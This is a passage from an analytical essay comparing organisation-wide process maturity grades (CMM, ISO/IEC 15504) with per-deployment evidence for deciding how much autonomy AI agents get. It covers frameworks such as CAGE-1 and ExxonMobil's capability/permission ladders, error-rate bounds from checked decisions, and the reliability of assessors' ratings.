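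Bach also described a gap between documents and actual work. He thought that efforts to make a process official often left a company with an oversimplified public process and a richer private one that staff had to practise "undercover". The hidden work in his account is better than the documents, while at the insurer it is worse, so a grade based on documents can be too low or too high. Meyer and Rowan's theory doesn't show how often such grades are wrong, because it is about organisations in general and gives no rate of decoupling for a company at level 3 or level 5. Appraisers who interview staff should catch some of the decoupling.

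### What the model leaves out about people

Bach argued that the CMM substituted good processes for good people. That could work, he said, only if the process contained the problem-solving itself. A computer can play consistently good chess by following a set of steps, but nobody has taught a person to play well that way, and software problems are at least as complex. He wanted staff to show "heroism", by which he meant taking the initiative on ambiguous problems. He thought companies could teach it and denied that it meant burning people out.

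Bach's evidence came mostly from successful companies. Microsoft and Borland were inventive, but the model's criteria put them at level 1, the same level as failed start-ups. IBM had mishandled a large project for the Federal Aviation Administration, yet a member of a government audit team told him that the company scored high for maturity.

Curtis replied that the model was meant to support talent. It deals mainly with coordination, because talented people still fail when their work does not fit together. He also argued that a low-maturity company has no software development ability of its own, so nobody can forecast how its next project will go without knowing who will be on it. He conceded that the CMM lacked many of the practices needed to attract, develop and keep good staff, and the institute was building a separate model for those.

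His point about heroes probably applies to agents too. If the insurer's agent is safe only because one engineer knows the claims system by heart, the agent should lose some autonomy the day she leaves.

The companies that Bach and Curtis cited are weak evidence for either side. Bach chose successful companies, and Curtis answered that most of the PC software companies in the magazines of 1983 and 1984 had since disappeared, but neither counted successes and failures at each maturity level. Curtis's explanation of the IBM case also creates a problem for his own side. IBM officials had admitted that the project bypassed many of the company's standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule, and Curtis took this as a sign that such processes matter. He may be right, but if IBM's rating was as high as Bach had heard, the company still bypassed its processes under pressure, which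 a high level should make unlikely.

Better evidence about how people fare under the model comes from Computer Sciences Corporation, a large IT contractor. *Enabling Process Discipline* (Adler, McGarry and colleagues, 2005) draws on interviews with developers and managers in two of its units that had reached level 5. The higher levels brought a considerable burden of paperwork, but team members usually felt that the discipline helped them work rather than coerced them. Adler and colleagues attributed the success partly to broad staff participation in writing the procedures, and partly to managers who kept committing time and money. McGarry and Decker (2002) reported in *Attaining Level 5 in CMM process maturity* that one of the company's centres took more than four years to reach level 5, from mid-1994 to November 1998. It was the sixth organisation in the world to do so.

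The interviews are good evidence that formal procedures don't always demoralise developers, but weaker evidence that the procedures improved the software, since people can like a procedure that prevents no defects. The two units also reached the top level, which makes them unusual among those that tried. Staff participation may well determine whether a procedure is useful. If the insurer's engineers had helped write the approval policy, one of them would surely have pointed out that nobody can read 150 repairs in two hours.

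### Working for the grade

Bach called chasing a higher level for its own sake "level envy", and thought the model's structure made it very hard to avoid. Curtis largely agreed about the facts. In the early 1990s he kept hearing executives say "Level 5 by 1995!", but by late 1994 they were talking about level 2 or 3. He shared Paulk and Garcia's worry about programmes that chase "yes" answers, and added that by the follow-up assessment everyone involved wants the next level and has no interest in finding faults, so the answers are "canned". That is a large concession from someone who helped write the model. The companies he described mostly wanted a better number, and a later section covers what happens when a contract depends on the level.

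Curtis blamed the way companies ran their programmes. He recommended planning improvements one process area at a time, without a schedule for reaching each level. Tying agents' autonomy to the organisation's maturity level would make that harder, because every manager who wanted more autonomy for an agent would be waiting for the next level.

Fayad and Laitinen worried about the cost, especially for beginners. If a company has no version control, an assessor has nothing to assess there, and the company would do better to spend the money on setting it up. They cited survey figures of almost $500 to $2,000 per person per year for process improvement, and about two years per level between levels 1 and 3. For a company with 200 software staff, four years would cost roughly $400,000 to $1.6 million. That covers the whole programme, and some of it presumably bought better work. Nobody in this exchange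 measured how much was spent preparing for the appraisal. Fayad and Laitinen also feared that small firms facing a compulsory certificate would buy an off-the-shelf solution that met the requirements on paper but not in spirit. A small insurer could buy an agent-approval policy in the same way.

By 1999 Bach had grown more comfortable with the CMM as a list of issues worth addressing, and objected mainly to its use as a philosophy of good engineering. Curtis had called it a set of guidelines for setting priorities. Their views were closer than their tone suggests, and neither description much supports a rule that lets an organisation give AI agents more autonomy once it reaches a given level.

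### What each side should expect to find

Neither side had the data to win the argument in 1994. Bach said that the success stories might show only what people can achieve when they work together on anything, and that the case would stay open without controlled comparisons between the CMM and its alternatives. Curtis would have liked a controlled experiment, but had "found few volunteers for the control group". That leaves comparisons between organisations that chose their own paths, in which a researcher might estimate something like

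defect density = a + b × level + effects of size, staff and task

Defect density is the number of defects found divided by the size of the software, and b is the change in defect density associated with one more level. If the levels are mostly paperwork, organisations of the same size, with equally able staff and equally difficult work, should deliver equally good software whatever their level, so b should be about zero. If the levels reflect how people work, b should be clearly negative. Adjusting for size, staff ability and difficulty matters because large firms can more easily afford appraisals, and highly rated firms may also hire better programmers or take on more familiar work. But if a level 3 company trains its programmers well, their skill is partly a result of the level, and adjusting for it would hide part of the level's effect. Researchers should therefore measure ability before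 the improvement programme begins.

Curtis's argument about heroes implies that results should depend more on who is on the project at low levels than at high ones. The advantage of a high level should also grow when schedules are tight, because other companies then drop their reviews. If the critics are right, results should depend on individuals about as much at level 5 as at level 1, and a tight schedule should hurt both.

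A small negative b would be harder to interpret. It could mean that every level helps a little, or that some companies changed how they work while others only wrote the documents. In the second case, whoever ran a gate would still need a way to tell the two groups apart, because their certificates would look the same.

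## The case for judging each deployment instead of the organisation

One response to certificates that look the same is to ignore them and look at what the agent does. On this view, permission should depend on evidence about one agent doing one task in one setting, so an insurer that plans projects badly could still earn autonomy for an excellent claims agent.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a working system of agents for scientific computing, states that "Autonomy must follow evidence." The agents may read files and edit a user's own workflow without asking, but they need a person's approval to submit any job. The builders want evidence that an agent can resubmit repaired jobs reliably without human correction before they let it do so unattended. They are gathering that evidence from failures and user feedback, and do not consider the maturity level of the user's organisation.

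### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. They illustrate this with an example in which only the user's role changes. The agent keeps the same model, tools and computer, and receives the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

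At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice, such as which literature to read more closely. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

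*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts all five levels of the scale.

The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also proposes autonomy certificates, which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent acts at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the results supported the case. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again, though a minor update could go through faster.

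Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. If it falls short, a standby user first approves or rejects its actions, then offers advice, then shares the work, until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

A certificate of this kind would limit what the agent does without showing that the limit is safe. For example, it could confirm that a refund agent always stops for approval above $100, but not that the smaller refunds are correct or that the person approving the larger ones reads them. Feng and colleagues list approval without reading, or "rubber stamping", as an open problem at level 4. The environment is also hard to define. A developer who sells one agent to 500 retailers might need 500 certificates,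 or a description of the environment so broad that it fits no retailer well. The essay reports no trial of either the certificates or the evaluation.

### Controls that work before the agent acts

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) presents a framework for deciding whether a company's agent is ready to deploy, based on the controls around it. The name stands for Control, Assurance, and Governance Evaluation. Evaluators score the agent on twelve dimensions, such as whether it acts under the right person's authority, whether something validates its tool calls, and whether staff can reconstruct afterwards what it did. Each score is 0 (uncontrolled), 1 (manual), 2 (defined), 3 (enforced) or 4 (assured).

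This scale resembles a maturity ladder, but it applies to one agent and gives less credit for documentation. A control scores 2 if the company has documented it but not consistently automated it, and 3 if software enforces it while the agent runs. A 4 also requires the company to monitor the control, keep evidence and be able to replay what happened. Sure calls for a 3 or a 4 on every high-risk dimension before an agent goes into production. The insurer's approval policy, which its engineer had no time to follow, would score 1 or 2.

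In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000 at a company where payments above $50,000 need a second approval. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it and record who requested it, which rule stopped it and that no instruction went to the bank. Evaluators then add the approval, replay the request and check that the payment goes through. Sure calls this "Prebind Assurance", meaning proof that the controls worked before an action took effect, whereas an ordinary log shows only what happened.

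The readiness levels then determine how much the agent may do:

| Readiness level | What the agent may do | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Experimental | Run in a sandbox | No access to production systems or sensitive data, and no tools that change anything |
| 1 Assisted | Find and summarise approved information | People remain fully responsible for any action |
| 2 Supervised | Prepare actions | A person approves each action before it takes effect |
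| 3 Controlled | Carry out limited actions | Set limits on authority, with policy, monitoring and evidence to match |
| 4 Assured | Carry out approved workflows | Enforcement and monitoring while it runs, safe failure, replayable evidence and periodic review |

The company also assembles a file on the agent, with a description of its purpose, tools and owner; a table of who may authorise what; test scenarios with stale data and missing approvals; and a record of the final decision. High-risk agents at levels 3 and 4 need a formal evaluation. Sure requires much less evidence for an agent that summarises public help pages than for one that can initiate refunds.

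Sure's cases are illustrations, so the improvements in their scorecards are not measured results. CAGE-1 also depends on the company around the agent. If the company's identity records are wrong or its policies are ambiguous, the framework can expose the problem but not fix it.

### ExxonMobil's two ladders

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example closer to practice, in which reviewers at the oil company ExxonMobil grade what an agent can do (C1 to C5) separately from what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5).

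| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | "Hands on": a person does the work and calls the agent for single, local tasks |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | "Instructions on": the agent recommends and people act |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse its actions or some other mitigation |
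| 4 | Plans and completes an open-ended workflow from a goal | "Mind on": people set the goal and limits beforehand and do not approve individual steps |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | "Mind off": people set policies and the agent decides within them |

Reviewers first assess capability, which fixes the highest autonomy they may consider, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. They then use ExxonMobil's existing questionnaire for AI projects to judge whether the risk at a given level is acceptable. They consider the possible impact, whether someone could reverse the agent's actions, who would be accountable and what could limit the damage. If the risk is too high, they consider lower levels of autonomy, down to A1. If even A1 is too risky, the application needs a redesign. In the earlier formula's terms, the autonomy limit is min(C, R), with no third cap for the organisation's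 maturity.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems, the first of which finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. A supervisor agent takes a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes parts of it to specialised agents, which locate the gap, read the job logs to find the cause and start a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent rates C3, but the whole system rates C4 because the agents together plan and carry out a workflow from a goal.

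ExxonMobil holds the backfill system at A3. An unsupervised backfill job could corrupt other data that depends on the same source, introduce unnoticed errors or waste a lot of computing, so a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in. Reviewers accepted a level as high as A3 because staff can check the output against the true data and reverse the repairs, and because each specialist agent reasons in short chains, typically of three or four steps. The system also passes the user's identity to every tool, limits how many times an agent can loop, and keeps audit records that nobody can alter.

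The second system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 unstructured reports a year. It searches records, reads drawings and equipment images, and runs calculations to size equipment. It rates C3 because it sends each question to the right specialist but does not break an open-ended goal into a plan. ExxonMobil keeps it at A2, so it only advises and engineers act on the advice. Engineers have no outside source of truth to check its conclusions against, and reading the evidence correctly often takes an engineer's tacit knowledge. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well, and a mistake could endanger people.

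This comparison is a good argument against relying on one grade. The same company, with the same governance, decided differently about two agents because their tasks differ in how easily people can check and undo the work. A company-wide level would not have distinguished them. But Zheng and colleagues give no error rates or incident counts for either system, so the permissions are based more on expert judgement about the task than on a record of results. They also leave to later work the question of how much such judgements vary between applications.

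### Where the organisation comes back in

Under ExxonMobil's method, the decision still depends on the organisation, because Zheng and colleagues define allowed autonomy partly by how much accountability it is willing to accept. They say the data system could also run at A2, where it would only recommend repairs. An organisation might start there, build confidence, "mature its rollback infrastructure" and then move to A3. It could also go back to A2 if conditions got worse.

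Rollback infrastructure, meaning the tools and routines for restoring the data to an earlier state, is a very specific kind of organisational readiness. As with the authorisation path in Goujon's design, a company may have it at level 2 or lack it at level 5. ExxonMobil also had a two-year-old responsible-AI programme, with trained risk advisers and an established process for taking in new projects. A company without anything similar may have nobody competent to answer the question about risk.

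*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends the idea to the period after approval. An agent's authority should stay justified by current evidence, operating conditions, organisational policy and the risk that stakeholders will tolerate, because any of these can change while the agent is working. People and organisations decide at least the policy and the tolerable risk, so testing the agent cannot determine them.

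The organisation's staff matter even when the evidence is mostly statistical. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set out a way to qualify one agent, on one workflow, together with the people who review its work. They tried it on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases, in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured after a CT scan. The agent also states how confident it is. A case goes to a human reviewer if that confidence is below a threshold, so

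share correct = (share accepted × agent's accuracy on those) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose the threshold and tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower confidence bound on the share correct reached the target. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases by itself and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Yet GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases to qualify at a target of 76%, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. If two agents are equally accurate, the one that better flags its doubtful answers can safely work with less supervision.

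However, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the reviewers were 90% accurate because nobody had carried out the reviews, and that figure also became the ceiling for the whole system. They are open about this and calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify. A hospital that wanted to rely on the result would have to measure its own clinicians' accuracy.

### A good control for the wrong failure

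A company can have every control that a maturity model requires and still lack one it needs. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) object in *The CASE Framework* that existing maturity models, including Microsoft's, measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether those activities suit the specific failure being addressed.

Their hypothetical example combines known kinds of failure. An IT agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a memory that other agents share. Those agents lock accounts and quarantine devices, and staff receive thousands of tickets that each look plausible. This could happen even at a company where every agent has a registered owner, gets regular performance reviews and looks healthy by itself. A label showing where the shared information came from, or an alarm when the number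 of lockouts jumped, could have stopped the spread.

Telukunta and colleagues divide the controls into four layers, which cover single agents, groups of agents, human oversight and the operation of a whole fleet. They classified 62 publicly documented failures and found that 82% involved more than one layer. AI models did the first classification and the lead author settled disagreements, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The objection is sound even without that figure, because a list of activities cannot show that any of them would interrupt a particular failure.

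But this also counts against judging agents one at a time. The login agent and every agent that reads its notes could each have an excellent record without anyone having tested what happens when they share a mistake. When agents share memory or tools, the deployment being judged has to be the whole group.

Telukunta and colleagues would tie autonomy to an error budget, a practice from the engineering of large online services:

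error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

If the target is 99.5% correct over 20,000 decisions, the error budget is 100. Agents get more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains, less as they use it up, and no further autonomy once it is gone. This rule applies to the deployment and is more responsive than a certificate.

They do not reject levels altogether, and they also offer a maturity model of their own. An organisation's score combines its weakest layer, with a weight of 0.6, and the average of all four, with a weight of 0.4. This avoids the worst fault of a plain average, because strong layers cannot fully make up for a missing one. The score for each layer still depends on how many kinds of control the organisation can document, so it also records whether controls exist, though from a list drawn up with particular failures in mind. All 35 deployments that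 they scored fell in the lowest band, but they worked from public documents and counted any control not mentioned there as absent. They did not test whether a higher score goes with less harm.

### Six hundred refunds without a mistake

Deployment records also have a serious weakness, because a short run of good results is compatible with many future errors. Suppose a retailer at maturity level 2 uses an agent to decide refund requests. An employee has checked each of the agent's first 600 decisions before any money moved and found no errors.

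The agent's true error rate need not be zero. If it were 0.5%, a run of 600 correct decisions would still occur about 5% of the time, because 0.995 multiplied by itself 600 times is roughly 0.05. At higher error rates such a run would be rarer. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing the harms of medical treatments, gives the usual shortcut, called the rule of three. For zero events in more than about 30 trials,

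upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials = 3/600 = 0.5%

The more exact formula, which *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to certify AI control policies, gives 1 − 0.05^(1/600), or 0.498%.

An error rate of 0.5% means 100 wrong refunds in the next 20,000. The real number may well be much smaller, but the record cannot rule out 100. The retailer would need 6,000 checked decisions without an error to lower the bound to 10 wrong refunds in 20,000, and 300,000 to lower it to one in 100,000.

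Whether 100 wrong refunds is too many depends on their size. If no refund can exceed $40, they cost at most $4,000. Checking all 20,000 at two minutes each would take about 667 hours of staff time, so the retailer would probably accept the errors. It should be less willing to accept a fault that pays the same fraudster 5,000 times in one night. Such a fault might be very rare, and 600 ordinary decisions provide almost no evidence about it.

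The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent and resemble the ones to come. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic. It easily could in the retailer's case. If the 600 requests came in 60 batches, each about a single cancelled concert, the agent may have faced only about 60 different decisions. The upper bound would then be near 5%, or 1,000 wrong refunds in 20,000.

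Better statistics can help with failures nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating, during testing, an upper limit on the chance that the next input will produce a new kind of failure. Testers stop once the limit is low enough, and the method controls the risk of stopping too early. In the simplest case, it too assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from one unchanging source. Fraudsters who study the agent and change their requests would break that assumption.

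### Who checks the checkers?

Zero errors found is only as good as the search for them, and the medical guide accordingly tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was. Suppose the retailer's staff would notice only half of the agent's wrong decisions. The upper bound then becomes

3 ÷ (600 × 0.5) = 1%

or 200 wrong refunds in 20,000. If the staff noticed none, the record would be worthless, and it would look exactly the same.

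*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people check agents depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. A clerk who has seen 400 correct refunds in a row may well check the next 200 less carefully. The later part of the record would then be weaker evidence than the earlier part, though each decision counts the same in the formula.

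An organisational assessment is useful here because the share of errors that checkers catch is essentially the "review efficiency" that an organisation starts to measure at level 4 of the original CMM. A level 2 retailer may never have calculated this share, but it could plant errors, as in the insurer's queue of repairs, and estimate it without first reaching level 4. If the staff reject 45 of 50 planted refunds, the estimated catch rate is 90% and the upper bound on the agent's error rate rises only to about 0.56%.

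### What each rule would permit

A second retailer, by contrast, is at maturity level 5 but has just installed a refund agent that nobody has tested. Its staff may be very good at noticing and reversing mistakes. But the agent has made no decisions, so there is no record from which to set an upper limit on its error rate, and the company's maturity level can't provide one.

Suppose that refunds are small and recoverable enough for the risk cap to allow grade 4 on the autonomy scale, where the agent acts by itself and people check a sample afterwards. An organisational gate allows grade 2, with a person approving each refund, at maturity level 2, and grade 4 at level 5. A deployment rule allows grade 4 once the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.5% or less, and grade 2 before that. The rules then give these results:

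| Rule | Level 2 retailer, 600 correct decisions | Level 5 retailer, untested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational gate alone | Grade 2 | Grade 4 |
| Deployment rule alone | Grade 4 | Grade 2 |
| Both, using the maturity level | Grade 2 | Grade 2 |
| Both, testing the necessary controls directly | Grade 4 if the controls pass, otherwise grade 2 | Grade 2 until the agent has a record |

The gate alone produces the worst result, because it lets an untested agent pay refunds without approval. The earlier formula had a separate cap for tested capability to prevent this. The deployment rule alone has a subtler flaw, because the level 2 retailer's record satisfies it regardless of how carefully anyone checked that record.

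Combining the record with the maturity level avoids both mistakes but treats the two retailers very unequally. At 40 refunds per working day, the level 5 retailer can collect 600 decisions in three weeks. The level 2 retailer would have to raise its maturity level, which might take two years per level, and its agent's good record would count for little in the meantime.

The last row replaces the general grade with tests of the controls that this agent needs:

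permitted autonomy = min(C, R, K)

C now comes from the agent's record, R is still the risk cap, and K is the highest autonomy that the tested controls can support. The retailer would have to show that its staff catch planted errors, that it can recover a wrong payment, and that someone can stop the agent within minutes at any hour. If staff caught 90% of the planted errors, the adjusted bound would be 0.56%, just above the 0.5% threshold, and the agent would need about 70 more correct decisions before it moved up. All this might take a few weeks.

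Even then, the retailer need not hand over everything at once. It could allow 1,000 unsupervised refunds of up to $40 each. At an error rate of 0.5%, about five would be wrong, costing at most $200, and staff could check all 1,000 before allowing more. Researchers on self-driving cars have formalised this approach. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how staged deployment limits the risk early on, while safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions.

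The supporters' point that controls decay still applies. Telukunta and colleagues saw this on platforms they had run, where override paths, rollback and automatic cut-offs kept their value only if staff exercised them in scheduled drills. A rule of this kind would therefore have to require repeat tests, perhaps every quarter. A high maturity level might be a reason to test less often, but it would be a poor reason to skip the repeat tests.

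### The morning after a model update

When the developer replaces the underlying model, the retailer's record restarts from zero, and a strict deployment rule would send the agent back to grade 2. The earlier record does lose value as evidence, because two versions can behave differently on the same request.

Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a record can provide. If a new model arrives every ten weeks, the retailer sees at most 2,000 refunds per version. Even if staff check all of them and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 0.15%, or 30 wrong refunds in 20,000. A rule that required a bound of 0.05% from live decisions alone would keep the agent under supervision permanently.

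The retailer can recover some of the lost evidence. Chatrath and colleagues would repeat the same qualification procedure on the new version after any material change to the agent or its tools. If the retailer has kept the 600 requests with their correct answers, this could take one night. But the old requests will not include new kinds of fraud, and they become less informative if anyone uses them to tune the agent.

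Carrying the old record over directly is harder to justify. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works out how far a self-driving car's safe operation in one setting supports a claim about another. The earlier evidence helps only if the assessor already has some confidence that the car is no less safe in the new setting, and even then the benefit levels off, however long the record is. The retailer's problem is a change to the software itself, which the method does not yet cover.

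Under an organisational gate, the new model would inherit whatever autonomy the old one had, because the gate does not account for model updates. A deployment rule would account for the update only if someone at the retailer knew about it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the retailer would therefore need a contract that fixes the version or requires notice before it changes.

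## Do different assessors give the same level?

An agent's autonomy should not depend on which team assessed the company. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same thing give the same result. It comes before the question of whether high levels go with fewer failures, because a grade with a lot of random error cannot predict anything well. El Emam, Briand and Smith, in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, therefore call reliability a necessary condition for validity.

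Agreement between assessors is not enough to show that a level is correct. Two assessors could agree and both be wrong if they accepted the insurer's approval log, which has a name beside every repair that nobody read.

### How ratings become a level

ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for assessing software processes, grew out of a 1990s project called SPICE. It grades the capability of each process, whereas the CMM grades the maturity of an organisation. El Emam and Birk explain this difference in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (1999), a study of how ISO/IEC 15504 grades relate to project results.

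Assessors rate several attributes of a process on a four-point scale. An attribute is "not achieved" if there is no evidence of it, "partially achieved" if there is some achievement, "largely achieved" if there is significant achievement, and "fully achieved" if nothing is missing. Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, set out the rule that turns these ratings into a capability level. For the first three levels, a process needs the following ratings:

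| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process achieves its purpose | Largely or fully | Fully | Fully |
| Staff manage time and resources | No requirement | Largely or fully | Fully |
| Staff document and control what the process produces | No requirement | Largely or fully | Fully |
| The process follows a standard definition | No requirement | No requirement | Largely or fully |
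| The process has suitable people and infrastructure | No requirement | No requirement | Largely or fully |

The choice between "largely" and "fully" can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose two assessors look at how a company maintains its live software. Both give "fully" for the two management attributes and "largely" for the definition and the resources. They disagree only on whether the process fully or largely achieves its purpose. A rating of "fully" puts the process at level 3, while "largely" puts it at level 1.

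### One process area, two maturity levels

A staged model applies an all-or-nothing rule to the whole organisation. The CMM had 18 process areas, with six at level 2, seven at level 3, two at level 4 and three at level 5. Assessors marked each one as satisfied or not satisfied, and one missed area was enough to keep an organisation below that area's level. Consider three companies:

| Company | Level 2 areas satisfied | Level 3 areas satisfied | Level 4 and 5 areas satisfied | Maturity level |
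|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 of 6 (not project planning) | 7 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 |

Organisations A and B are two levels apart although they differ in only one area, while B and C have the same level despite differing in twelve. A test for widening autonomy based on these levels would therefore treat B's and C's agents the same way.

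The rule also magnifies small errors. Suppose an assessment team wrongly fails a satisfied area 5% of the time, independently of the other areas. Company A deserves level 3, but the chance that the team passes all 13 of its areas is

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

The team would put Company A at level 2 about 22% of the time and at level 1 about 26% of the time. Company B could instead be rated too high. If a team wrongly passes B's project planning and gets everything else right, it will put B at level 3 rather than level 1.

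In practice, errors are probably not independent, since a strict team is likely to be strict about everything. A would then have a better than 51% chance of getting the right level, but its result would depend heavily on which team it hired.

### Two assessors in the same interview

Researchers in the SPICE trials measured how often assessors agree. They had two or more assessors attend the same interviews and read the same documents, then rate each process separately before discussing it. The usual statistic was Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

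kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two assessors each pass 70 of 100 practices and give the same verdict on 80. If they had each passed practices at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 58% on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

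El Emam, Briand and Smith used an assessment from 1996 at a British aircraft maker, in a department that wrote software for testing aircraft electronics on the ground. An assessor from inside the company and one from outside rated each of 15 processes. Agreement varied enormously, as a selection of the results shows:

| Process | Identical ratings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Managing quality | 100% | 1.00 |
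| Controlling versions and changes | 93% | 0.92 |
| Project planning | 88% | 0.79 |
| Peer review | 74% | 0.50 |
| Quality assurance | 52% | 0.28 |
| Maintenance | 16% | −0.13 |

Assessors agreed perfectly on four processes. Nine processes passed a statistical test for a kappa above 0.4, the minimum El Emam and colleagues chose, and six failed. One of the six was software testing, where assessors agreed on 94% of ratings, but nearly all the ratings fell in one category, which left little variation for showing agreement beyond chance. The failures in peer review, quality assurance and maintenance are more worrying for a gate on agents' autonomy, because those processes come closest to checking and repairing an agent's work.

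Bias explains some of the disagreement. The inside assessor for maintenance was the company's Chief Systems Designer, who gave much lower ratings than the outsider. For quality assurance, the inside assessor gave higher ratings than the outsider and defended them by citing things he knew that the interviewees had not mentioned. He may have been right, but a second team without an insider would not have known those things.

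Some of the disagreement also came from the scale itself. For the process of writing code, kappa was only 0.33, but it rose to 0.68 when El Emam and colleagues merged the top two points of the scale into one and the bottom two into another. The assessors mostly agreed on whether a practice was good or bad, and disagreed more about how good or bad it was. The rule for capability levels depends on that degree.

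Assessors' experience also affects their ratings. In *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments*, El Emam, Simon and colleagues (1998) cite research in which assessors who had only taken the training gave substantially different ratings from those who had done at least one real assessment. They add that two people may write down different things after hearing the same answer.

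Agreement was better in the assessments that Simon and colleagues studied at Sanofi, a French drug company. Two assessors rated 40 cases, each covering one process in one project or in the wider organisation. Simon and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives more weight to a disagreement between "not" and "fully" than to one between neighbouring points. Kappa was 0.60 to 0.86 for the five attributes and 0.70 for the resulting capability level. Conditions were favourable, though, because the same two people did all the ratings, both came from outside the company, and they had worked together before.

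*Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) pooled 70 such cases from seven European organisations. A quarter had a kappa below 0.44, half were below 0.62, and a quarter were above 0.78. El Emam labelled values under 0.45 "poor" and values over 0.78 "excellent", but these labels only compare an assessment with other assessments. Nobody had worked out how much agreement a decision such as awarding a contract requires. El Emam also left out one extreme case of assessor bias, apparently the Chief Systems Designer's. That is reasonable when setting a benchmark, but a company whose agents depended on that assessor's ratings would still be exposed to the bias.

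### Do the process areas rise and fall together?

A different test of reliability uses only one set of ratings per organisation. If several process areas all reflect the same underlying maturity, an organisation that satisfies one should usually satisfy the others. Researchers call this internal consistency and usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form,

alpha = N × r ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

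where N is the number of areas and r is the average correlation between them. With five areas and an average correlation of 0.79, alpha is about 0.95.

Jung and Goldenson (2002), in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model*, calculated alpha from 676 CMM assessments that assessors reported to the Software Engineering Institute between January 2000 and April 2002. They set the minimum at 0.9, as is commonly recommended for scores used in important decisions. Alpha was 0.95 for the level 2 areas across all 676 organisations and 0.96 for the level 3 areas in the 408 organisations assessed on them. Humphrey and Curtis, in their reply to Bollinger and McGowan, had earlier reported 0.90 for the 1987 questionnaire.

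This is decent evidence that the level 2 areas belong together and that the level 3 areas do too. But among the 78 organisations assessed on every level, the areas at levels 4 and 5 formed a single group. A rule that gives agents more autonomy at level 5 than at level 4 would therefore need other support.

Some of the highest figures mean less than they seem to. For the 156 organisations assessed up to level 4 or beyond, alpha for the level 2 areas was 1.0, the maximum. But only one of those organisations was at level 1, and the other 155 must have satisfied all the level 2 areas to reach a higher level. The 1.0 therefore shows only that the one organisation failed all five areas in the calculation.

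The generally high values of alpha may also come from how companies prepare and how appraisals are done. Companies that wanted a level had to satisfy all of its areas, so they probably worked on them together and arranged an appraisal when all were ready. The areas' ratings would then rise together even if nothing in software engineering connected them. One team also rates all the areas in an appraisal, so a generous team could pass nearly everything and a harsh one fail nearly everything, which would raise alpha while making the level depend more on the team. Measuring internal consistency therefore cannot replace having a second team rate the same company.

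### Two teams, two sets of projects

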